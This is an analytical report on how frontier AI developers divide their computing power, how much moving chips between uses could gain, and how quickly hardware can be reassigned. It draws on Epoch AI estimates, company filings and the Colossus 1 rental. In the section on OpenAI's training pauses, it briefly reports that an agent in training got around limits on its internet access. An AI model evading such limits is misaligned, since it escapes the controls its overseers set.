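In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI computing power running worldwide at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had over 1 million H100e and SpaceXAI 0.6 to 0.7 million, and the three companies together accounted for 20% to 30% of the world total. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI model developers within Google and Meta, added roughly another 15%, so the five together probably used less than half.

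In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) updated these figures, giving a median and a 90% interval for each developer. The column for 2024 comes from its documentation.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2024 | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 3.8× |
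| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 3.0× |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its total power capacity over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To turn that into chips, Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's recent sales. A megawatt of IT power runs about 690 H100s, or about 480 Blackwells worth 1,210 H100e. OpenAI still rents many Hopper chips, so its average comes to about 890 H100e per megawatt:

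1,950 MW × 890 H100e per MW ≈ 1.74 million H100e

The 1,950 figure is the published 1,900 after small corrections for rounding and accuracy. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that OpenAI was quoting the power of whole buildings, including cooling, which would make the estimate too high. As a check, Epoch AI converted OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion into chips at that year's rental prices, which gave 1.64 million H100e. The two methods agree less well for 2024, when the cloud bill converts to 506,000 H100e.

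The figure for Anthropic comes from a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's own. OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, but Anthropic's data centers provide some evidence that the number is about right. Amazon's Project Rainier campus for Anthropic in Indiana held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips (470,000 H100e) by then, and another in Mississippi may have added 200,000 H100e. Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips and TPUs. Its 2025 cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller fleet, but cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the gap.

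The estimate for DeepMind involves the most guesswork. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's AI computing power served Google Cloud in 2025. That half includes outside customers who rent chips, but also businesses that use Gemini, DeepMind's own model. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other:

DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

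46% × 3.42 million H100e running at Google ≈ 1.6 million

Epoch AI considers anything from a third to two thirds plausible. For 2024, it had no statement from Google to start from and calls its range "a fairly unprincipled guess". DeepMind's growth rate in the table therefore means little.

Epoch AI assumes that Meta's laboratory used about 52% of the company's running chips. Most of the rest went to recommender systems, which choose the posts and adverts people see. The evidence includes analysts' offhand remarks on a podcast in mid-2025 and SemiAnalysis's estimate that the laboratory received about half of the chips Meta added that year. SpaceXAI's computing power is the easiest to estimate because the company has described its Memphis sites in detail. Those sites had 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and the company probably used about 61,000 elsewhere. The documentation gives a total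 of 635,000 after allowing for the chance that more of Colossus 2 was already running.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. If chips take one quarter to deploy, that was 38% of the 16 million running worldwide. If they take two quarters, only 12 million were running, and the figures for Google and Meta would also be lower because they are calculated from the number of chips those companies had bought. The total would then be about 5.6 million, or 47%, so the share is under half with either lag. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which could add as much as 5 percentage points to the share.

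A year earlier, the five developers had about 1.5 million of roughly 5 million H100e running, or 29%. Their share has probably kept rising since 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. Because chips are also improving, Epoch AI expects OpenAI's computing power to more than triple, while the stock of all chips sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

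Some of the growth comes directly from other users. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone has about 280,000 H100e, nearly a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The deal moved chips from one of the five developers to another, so it didn't change their combined share. SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million H100e for itself in mid-2026 because Colossus 2 had grown so much.

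Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). About half, $5 billion, went to short-term capacity, which cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. Its computing and infrastructure spending was nearly five times that of a year earlier, but its number of chips probably grew by a smaller factor.

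### Serving users, experiments and final training runs

A developer uses its chips mainly to serve users, run experiments, and carry out the final training runs that produce its released models. Experiments include testing ideas at small scale, generating training data, and training models that are never released.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on computing to serve users. The estimate draws on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. The $5 billion consists of $3 billion for training and $2 billion for research. The research figure is partly an assumption, because the reports gave it as $1 billion a year after spreading the cost over "multiple years", and Epoch AI took that to mean two.

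OpenAI's final training runs cost about $0.5 billion, or 9.6% of its R&D computing total. Most of that was GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. The share of R&D computing that went to final runs doesn't depend much on how OpenAI spread its research costs. It would be 8% if they were spread over three years and 12% if they weren't spread at all.

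*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for Epoch AI, found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both had to publish their R&D computing costs when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million. Final training runs took 22.6% of this at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, so the central estimate is under 30% for all three companies.

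The R&D totals for the Chinese companies are firm, but the cost of their final runs is not. Denain and Wu estimated how many operations each released model took to train, then converted operations into money:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The estimates use an assumed chip speed of 15% to 35% of peak for ordinary training. For reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from the results of its own attempts, the article gives 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another. The MiniMax result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without that model, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%. Z.ai's R&D total leaves out hardware the company owns, so its true share is probably a little lower.

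These are also shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If final runs took 10% of spending but got twice as much arithmetic out of each chip-hour as experiments do, they would account for about 18% of the arithmetic, still a minority. The sample is small, though, covering three companies for about a year each, and only OpenAI was at the frontier.

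More recent evidence covers the larger split, between serving users and everything else. Anthropic reported its computing costs in its IPO filing, so the totals are much more reliable than leaked projections. The table counts free access to Claude, Anthropic's model, as serving users, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives an upper estimate of what that access costs.

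| Developer | Period | Serving users | R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 26% | 74% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | at most 49% | at least 51% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | at most 34% | at least 66% |

Anthropic's R&D share includes its own staff's use of Claude, which may be considerable. The company doesn't separate training from research, so outsiders can't tell how much of its 66% went to final training runs. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, about 60% of its cloud bill. That share falls between those in the two rows.

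OpenAI's final training runs probably took an even smaller share of its R&D computing budget in 2025. That budget grew from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, yet Epoch AI estimates that the final run for GPT-5, released that year, used less computing power than the one for GPT-4.5.

### The most that reallocation could gain

If one kind of work uses a fifth of the chips, moving all the others to it multiplies its computing power by five. To compare such a gain with new production, let *k* be the factor gained and *D* the doubling time of production. After *m* months, production has grown by a factor of 2^(*m* ÷ *D*). Setting that equal to *k* gives

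equivalent months of growth = *D* × log2(*k*)

so a gain of *k* is worth log2(*k*) doublings. For a developer that puts a fifth of its chips into one training run, the ceiling is log2(5) ≈ 2.3 doublings. At a doubling time of nine months, that is about 21 months of growth in production. OpenAI's own computing power has been quadrupling every year, which is a doubling every six months, so for OpenAI a fivefold gain would be worth only about 14 months of its usual growth.

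A fifth of a developer's fleet is a reasonable share for a very large run. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in mid-2024, when it had roughly 200,000 H100e, so a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s would have been between a fifth and a half of its fleet. The run made up only about 7% of the year's spending, including the cost of serving users, partly because it occupied its cluster for only three to five and a half months. Using 7% in the formula would suggest that OpenAI could have made the run 14 times as large, which would have required training on its whole fleet all year.

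The same calculation gives a ceiling for other uses and users. The rows for Anthropic and for OpenAI's R&D are based on shares of spending, which are only a rough guide to shares of chips.

| Use or user | Present share | Largest gain | Equivalent growth in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | 20% of a developer's chips | 5× | 21 months |
| Anthropic's paying customers, first half of 2026 | 27% of its computing | 3.7× | 17 months |
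| OpenAI's R&D, 2025 | half of its computing | 2× | 9 months |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 52% of Meta's running chips | 1.9× | 8 months |
| The five largest developers together | 38% of the world's running chips | 2.6× | 12 months |
| OpenAI alone | 11% of the world's running chips | 9× | 29 months |

No developer would go all the way to these ceilings, because each doubling takes twice as many chips from other work as the one before. For example, a developer with 100,000 chips might use 20,000 to train one large model, 30,000 to run experiments and 50,000 to serve users. Doubling the training run would take 20,000 chips from experiments. Taking the other 10,000 as well would make the run 2.5 times its original size, a gain equivalent to about 12 months of production. Expanding the run to five times its original size would gain another 9 months, but it would take all the chips that serve users.

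Giving up experiments to free chips for a larger training run can make that run a worse investment, because developers use experiments to find out which ideas are worth trying at full scale. A developer behind the leaders should need fewer experiments because it can copy what already works, but Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. The number of chips a developer has doesn't always determine the size of its training runs. OpenAI had several times as many chips when it trained GPT-5 as when it trained GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks it chose a smaller run for GPT-5 because scaling up the later stages of training would have taken more time while competitors were releasing models.

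An AI company that moves computing from paying customers to training can lose sales immediately. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made $16.3 billion in sales using $2.4 billion of computing for paying customers, or almost $7 per dollar of computing. It told investors that demand exceeded its capacity, so each dollar of computing moved from customers to training could have cost it up to $7 in sales. Those sales also help pay for future chips. Anthropic still devoted at least twice as much computing to R&D as to paying customers, so it must have expected that research to be very valuable.

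The loss is smaller if the move is temporary. A developer that uses its experimental chips for a three-month run loses only three months of experiments. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic manages its different chips as one pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive. If it does this well, a larger training run has to be worth more to the company than the work it displaces. The ceilings also assume that any chip can be used in the run, regardless of its age or location.

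A developer can gain only once from moving all its chips to one run, because after that, its runs can grow only as fast as its whole fleet.

### How the reserve shrinks

Taking chips from other users becomes less useful as the leading developers' share of the world's chips grows. Epoch AI illustrated this with two developers that start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

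share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

The share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Each doubling uses up one doubling of the reserve, or nine months of production at the recent pace.

| Share of the world's chips | Largest gain from other users | Equivalent growth in production |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5× | 21 months |
| 40% | 2.5× | 12 months |
| 80% | 1.25× | 3 months |

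The illustration's starting point is close to the real one, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 18% of what was running. But the world's stock has grown more slowly than in the illustration, at 2.6 times a year. If the two companies kept quadrupling their computing power each year, their combined share would double in about 1.6 years and reach 80% in a little over three. They may not keep up that pace, particularly if they have to pay short-term prices for much of their computing power.

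The five largest developers' share of existing computing power rose from about 29% to 38% in 2025. Taking over everyone else's computing power could therefore multiply their own by at most 2.6, down from 3.4. That reduction equals three to four months of production growth, if the weak 2024 estimates are right.

In practice, these developers can't get all of the remaining 62%. Cloud companies have committed much of their capacity under long contracts, and Meta has little reason to give up recommender systems that support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year. Other chips run open models, image and video generators, or research in biology and robotics. Some of those users would sell their access at a high enough price, but as leading developers' share rises, the remaining users are likely to be those least willing to sell.

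A developer that has bought all the outside capacity it can still has the option of moving chips between its own uses. The two reserves add up:

total doublings available = log2(1 ÷ developer's share of the world) + log2(1 ÷ run's share of the developer)

For OpenAI at the end of 2025, with a fifth of its chips in one run, that would be 3.2 + 2.3 = 5.5 doublings, or about four years of production growth. For a developer with 80% of the world's chips, the first term would be 0.3, but the second would still be 2.3 because it depends only on how the developer divides its own chips.

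## How quickly training hardware can be moved to other work

A developer that wants more chips for one job can take them from another of its own jobs or rent them from another company. Within one company, the move can take minutes, because only the software changes. Between companies, it took weeks in the best-documented case, and existing contracts can delay it for years.

### Saving a run and handing over its chips

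Developers can stop a training run at almost any time without losing much work, because they regularly save a copy of its state, called a checkpoint. The checkpoint contains the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), usually two running averages for each weight, and a record of which data the run has already used. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at four bytes a number, that comes to:

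1 trillion weights × 3 numbers × 4 bytes = 12 terabytes

Fast storage can load the checkpoint quickly. According to notes published with DeepSeek's *Day 6*, a February 2025 account of how the Chinese developer runs its models, the company's file system can read about 7 terabytes a second from 180 machines. At a hundredth of that speed, loading would still take less than three minutes.

The scheduler, the program that assigns a cluster's chips to jobs, signals a training run to finish its current step and save a checkpoint. It then ends the run's processes, which clears the chips' memory, and starts the next job on the same machines. If a run stops without warning, it loses all work since its last checkpoint, an average of half an hour if it saves every hour.

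Starting the next job often takes longer than stopping the old one. The new program has to connect its chips to one another, load its model and warm up. *LiveR* (2026), a paper on resizing training runs while they continue, reports that startup can take nearly 60 seconds for 32 GPUs and a fairly small model, even on a fast network. Most companies still stop and restart a run to change its size, which takes minutes each time. A run on 100,000 chips probably takes longer to restart because it has more connections to set up and more parts that can fail.

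A model that serves users can restart much faster if its weights stay close to the chips. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, that moves an idle model's weights from the GPUs to the server's ordinary memory. For one large model spread over eight GPUs, this frees the chips in about one second and restores the model in about four seconds, compared with over four minutes to start it from scratch.

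Switching time matters most when chips change jobs often. A chip that moves twice a day and loses ten minutes each time wastes about 1.4% of the day. In Ant's records, if the system lent out a chip after a minute without requests, its owner wanted it back about 99 times a day. Restarts would take 6.6 hours of the day at four minutes each, but less than seven minutes at four seconds each.

### Moving chips between serving and research every day

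In early 2025 DeepSeek used all its machines to serve users during the busy daytime hours and gave some of them to research and training at night. Over 24 hours at the end of February, it served its V3 and R1 models on as many as 278 machines, and on 226.75 on average. Each machine had eight H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China. The difference between the peak and the average shows how much time the company could have freed:

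(278 − 226.75) machines × 8 chips × 24 hours ≈ 9,800 chip-hours

If DeepSeek had freed all of this capacity during an eight-hour night, it would have had about 1,230 chips for other work, a little over half of the 2,224 that served users at the peak. DeepSeek did not publish how long each changeover took, but switching every day would hardly be worthwhile if a changeover took more than an hour or two.

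Chips that are available only at night are better for experiments than for a large training run, which needs the same number of chips for weeks. A run that loses half its chips every morning would have to restart at a different size or wait until evening. DeepSeek charged less at night, which encourages customers to move work into those hours and leaves fewer chips for other work.

Ant's study suggests that there is a lot of idle time during the day too. Shi and colleagues replayed a week of requests to less popular models running on 1,100 H20 chips and found that the company could lend out about 38% of the chips' time. If bringing a model back took four minutes, the share would fall below 8%, because users would wait too long for their first answer. Most idle periods lasted only about a minute, but periods of over an hour made up more than half of the idle time.

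The 38% is an upper limit because it assumes that borrowers always have work to run and that every copy of a model is idle at the same time. Shi and colleagues tested lending on a single machine for four hours per method. The borrower produced 22% more tokens per hour it held the chips when they paused its requests and resumed them later than when they restarted the requests from the beginning. They had not yet run an end-to-end test of the part of the system that lends chips for reinforcement learning.

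Reinforcement learning is well suited to borrowing chips that normally answer users, because it spends part of its time on nearly the same work: generating attempts at tasks, called rollouts. *DynaTrain* (2026) describes how chips can also move within a reinforcement learning run, from generating rollouts to updating the model, instead of sitting idle until the next phase.

Taking chips back is harder when the rollout system has to reload the serving model. *ROSE* (2026) found that reloading takes tens of seconds, which is too long for many live services. Its test replayed a day of real requests on eight H800s, which used an average of 18.9% of their processing capacity. The test used a small model, so the percentage may not apply to a large developer, but the result supports Ant's finding that companies reserve far more chips than they need on average.

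Anthropic also manages its chips as one pool, but it hasn't disclosed how it divides them or how long a switch takes. The published switching times therefore come from Chinese companies and research systems, which use far fewer chips than the largest American developers.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI interrupted some of its training twice in 2026 for safety reasons. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

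In late September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed how many chips the pauses freed or what it did with them. Chips that had been generating rollouts could have switched to serving users within minutes, if the paused models were the only obstacle. OpenAI may have used the chips reserved for the large run for smaller experiments or left them idle, because a company that expects to restart within two weeks has reason to keep a large cluster together. The pauses show that a developer can stop using training hardware quickly, but not how quickly it can put that hardware to other work.

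### Colossus 1

The best-documented transfer between companies is the rental of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI built to train its Grok models. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, agreed in May to rent the whole site to Anthropic.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | xAI starts converting a former Electrolux building |
| September 2024 | 100,000 H100s running |
| July 2025 | Site reaches about 276,000 H100e |
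| 6 May 2026 | Anthropic announces that it will use the whole site |
| May and June 2026 | Capacity increases in stages, at a reduced fee |
| 1 June 2026 | Date by which Epoch AI assumes Anthropic was using the site |

Anthropic said it would get more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month". Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) infers from that announcement that use began on 1 June. Outsiders can't easily check the date, because satellite images show cooling equipment but not whose software is running.

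The full handover may have taken a little longer. SpaceX's filing for its share sale, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), describes capacity "ramping in May and June 2026", but the agreement also covered part of Colossus 2, so the June increase may have happened there. The time from announcement to use was therefore between a few weeks and two months. The companies haven't disclosed how long they negotiated beforehand.

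xAI took a little over four months to get the site's first 100,000 H100s running, which was unusually fast, and about 15 months to bring the site to its present size. Anthropic received the finished site in much less time because the power, cooling and network were already working. Anthropic also didn't have to adapt its software to an unfamiliar chip, since it already ran Claude on Nvidia GPUs.

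The transfer is weaker evidence about how quickly a developer could take chips away from an active frontier training run, because SpaceX had probably already moved its most important work out of Colossus 1. It said in its filing that it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. Anthropic said the new capacity would directly help its paying subscribers, and it raised several usage limits on the day of the announcement. This means that hardware built for training was going to inference at a company that was short of capacity.

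Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* claims that xAI couldn't use the site to train Grok because it combined different types of chip. Mixing chips does slow training, because all the chips usually work on each step together and the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Colossus 1 has about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s. If each chip got the same share of the work, the B200s would run at the speed of an H100, and the site would perform like 230,000 H100s instead of 276,000, a loss of 17%.

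A loss of that size makes training less efficient but doesn't prevent it. Epoch AI notes that xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs at the site in February 2025, before the B200s arrived. A newer site with only Blackwell chips was a better place for the next large run, so the older one was easier to give up.

Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). Either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The companies have since expanded the arrangement. According to Anthropic's filing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the total is now up to $120.5 billion, and the monthly cost will be about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all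 the capacity, expected in December 2026.

SpaceX now rents capacity to other developers too. Google reportedly pays it about $920 million a month (Business Today, *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*), and the smaller developer Reflection AI is also a customer (Khaleej Times, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, 2026). An AI developer that builds more capacity than it needs can evidently become a cloud company within months.

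### Why some chips suit training and others suit inference

The chips in a large training run exchange results at every step, so they need fast links and should be of one type and close together. For inference, a group of chips large enough to hold the model can answer requests without communicating with any other group, so a company can spread its groups over many buildings and use different chips in each.

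Moving chips from training to inference is easier than moving them from inference to training. A cluster of 100,000 chips can be split into thousands of separate serving groups as soon as the software is ready, but combining a thousand serving groups in fifty buildings into one training cluster requires new network links. Even with those links, long distances between sites slow some of the data exchanges.

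Inference depends more on memory than training does, while training uses a chip's arithmetic capacity more fully because it processes many tokens together. For example, the H20 does only 15% as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, which makes it a poor chip for frontier training, but Ant runs live services on more than a thousand of them.

Anthropic says that customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need computing in their own region to meet legal requirements. A hospital that must keep its data in Europe can't run inference on a free cluster in Memphis, even if the cluster is fast enough.

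Software can tie a model to one maker's chips. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked the speed of a new DeepSeek model from its release. On AMD's chips the model ran very slowly at first, and after 26 days of software work it was more than 100 times as fast. A company that moves to an unfamiliar chip could therefore have working hardware for weeks before it can use that hardware well. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so it has already done much of this work and can rent from more suppliers than a developer that uses only one type of chip.

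Developers do their largest training runs on their newest and largest clusters, which frees the older ones. The older clusters often move to inference because answering a customer's question takes only one group of chips.

A new type of chip takes much longer to become important for inference, even though it may be better at the work. Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips in late 2024, and they made up about half of the world's installed arithmetic capacity by mid-2026. If Rubin, which began shipping around August 2026, follows the same path, it will reach half in early 2028.

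A developer with many users can't base its main model on a chip it has only in small numbers. An eight-GPU H100 server holds 640 gigabytes of memory, and a rack of 72 B300s holds about 20,700, more than 30 times as much. A model designed to fill most of such a rack would be too slow or expensive on older servers, so the developer could offer it only to as many users as its new racks could handle. Until it has enough new racks, the developer is likely to release a smaller model and use the first new clusters to train larger ones.

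### How many tokens a training cluster could serve

An example shows what a large training cluster could do if its owner switched it to inference. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s, each doing 10^15 operations a second, which is about the chip's peak for 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose also that the software uses 30% of this and that the model needs 2 × 10^12 operations for each token:

tokens per second = chips × operations per second × share used ÷ operations per token

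100,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 ÷ (2 × 10^12) = 15 million tokens a second

That is about 1.3 trillion tokens a day. DeepSeek generated 168 billion tokens on the day it described, using a much smaller model and about 1,800 chips.

The 30% is an assumption, and memory speed can make it impossible to reach. A model needs roughly two operations for each weight it uses, a multiplication and an addition, so this one uses a trillion weights per token. At one byte each, those weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. Suppose the owner divides the cluster into groups of 24 H100s. Each chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a group holds 1,920. DeepSeek's software reads memory at 3,000 gigabytes a second on each H800, and an H100's memory is about as fast, so a group can read about 72,000 gigabytes a second.

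To write the next token for every request it is handling, a group reads all the weights once and the saved conversation data of each request:

time per step = (1,000 GB + requests × conversation data per request) ÷ 72,000 GB per second

tokens per second = requests ÷ time per step × number of groups

If the group handles only one request, it reads the whole model to write a single token. If it handles many requests together, each read produces one token for every request, but each request takes up memory. The table uses an assumed 100 kilobytes per token of conversation, so a 200,000-token conversation takes 20 gigabytes.

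| Conversation data per request | Requests per group | Limit set by memory speed | What the cluster can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GB | 1 | 0.3 million tokens a second | 0.3 million |
| 20 GB | 10 | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| 20 GB | 46 (memory full) | 7.2 million | 7.2 million |
| 5 GB | 184 (memory full) | 29 million | 15 million, limited by arithmetic |

For the long conversations typical of AI agents, the cluster produces at most about half of the 15 million tokens a second. For shorter ones, its memory is fast enough to reach the full rate. If the cluster had H200s, which do the same arithmetic but have more and faster memory, it could serve the long conversations at roughly the full rate too. Li's Inference Performance Index tries to measure this kind of difference.

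The calculation leaves out delays in the links between chips, which would lower every row, and the time needed to read users' prompts. Tests on real systems give an idea of how much these omissions matter. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) measured 22,300 output tokens a second on each eight-GPU H100 server running DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek itself reported about 14,800 on its H800 servers. The model uses about 37 billion weights per token, or 7.4 × 10^10 operations, so the servers used 21% and 14% of 10^15 operations a second per chip:

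22,300 ÷ 8 × 7.4 × 10^10 ≈ 2.1 × 10^14

14,800 ÷ 8 × 7.4 × 10^10 ≈ 1.4 × 10^14

At those rates, the example cluster would generate between 7 and 10 million tokens a second. Both measurements count only the servers that generate answers, not those that process prompts. DeepSeek's service processed 266 billion prompt tokens that it hadn't already stored, more than it generated, so a complete service would generate fewer tokens than these figures suggest. Software improvements since early 2025 would raise the output. A reasonable estimate for the cluster is several million tokens a second, less than the simple formula gives but still several times what DeepSeek's whole service generated in early 2025.

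### Contracts and committed customers

A company that rents its chips under a long contract can usually change what they do within hours, but it can't easily return them. Tom's Hardware lists the terms that Anthropic disclosed when it filed to sell shares:

| Supplier | Hardware | Contract runs | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027 |
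| Broadcom | Google TPUs | Five years | Only if Broadcom defaults |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | To May 2033 | After an unremedied breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Google | Google TPUs | To July 2033 | After an unremedied breach by Google |
| Amazon | Trainium and other chips | To April 2036 | After an unremedied breach by Amazon |

The fixed periods in the SpaceX agreement don't appear in the earlier summary of its terms, so the companies may have added them when they expanded the deal. If neither side can give the required three months' notice before January 2027, the first of this hardware could return to SpaceX or go to another customer in about April 2027. SpaceX can also end the agreement, so Anthropic could lose the capacity if SpaceX wanted it for Grok.

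Most of Anthropic's other commitments are much firmer. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* relays a Reuters report that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, and that about 80% of this either could not be canceled or had to be paid regardless of use. To get those chips, a rival would have to offer Anthropic enough to give up capacity it was already paying for, and the supplier would have to allow the transfer.

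Long contracts also bind the suppliers. Amazon can't take back chips it has promised to Anthropic if another customer offers a higher price. Developers often reserve new capacity before it exists. Anthropic, for example, says it buys computing 12 to 18 months ahead. A developer that suddenly needs more computing has to look for short-term capacity or an owner with a spare cluster.

Commitments to customers also limit how a company can reassign its own chips. A developer that has promised businesses a reliable service can't move all its serving chips to training for a month, even though its scheduler could do it in an afternoon. It can delay batch jobs, which customers have agreed to wait for, and limit free users before paying ones. These steps free chips quickly but may not free enough for a frontier training run.

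| Move | Time |
|---|---|
| Bringing back a model kept in a server's memory | About 4 seconds |
| Restarting a training job on a different number of chips | Minutes |
| Moving part of a fleet between serving and research | Hours at most |
| Adapting a new model to another maker's chips | Weeks |
| Transferring a working data centre to another company | Weeks to two months |
| Ending the most flexible of Anthropic's large contracts | 90 days, after a fixed period |
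| New production matching the installed stock | 9 to 10 months at recent growth, about 15 if production stays flat |
| A new chip generation reaching half of installed arithmetic | More than 18 months |
| Waiting for a long-term contract to end | 5 to 10 years |

A developer can thus have its models running in another company's data centre well before factories could make as many chips as the world now has. But one data centre holds far fewer chips than that. Colossus 1 has about 276,000 H100e, roughly as many as factories made every four days in the second quarter of 2026.
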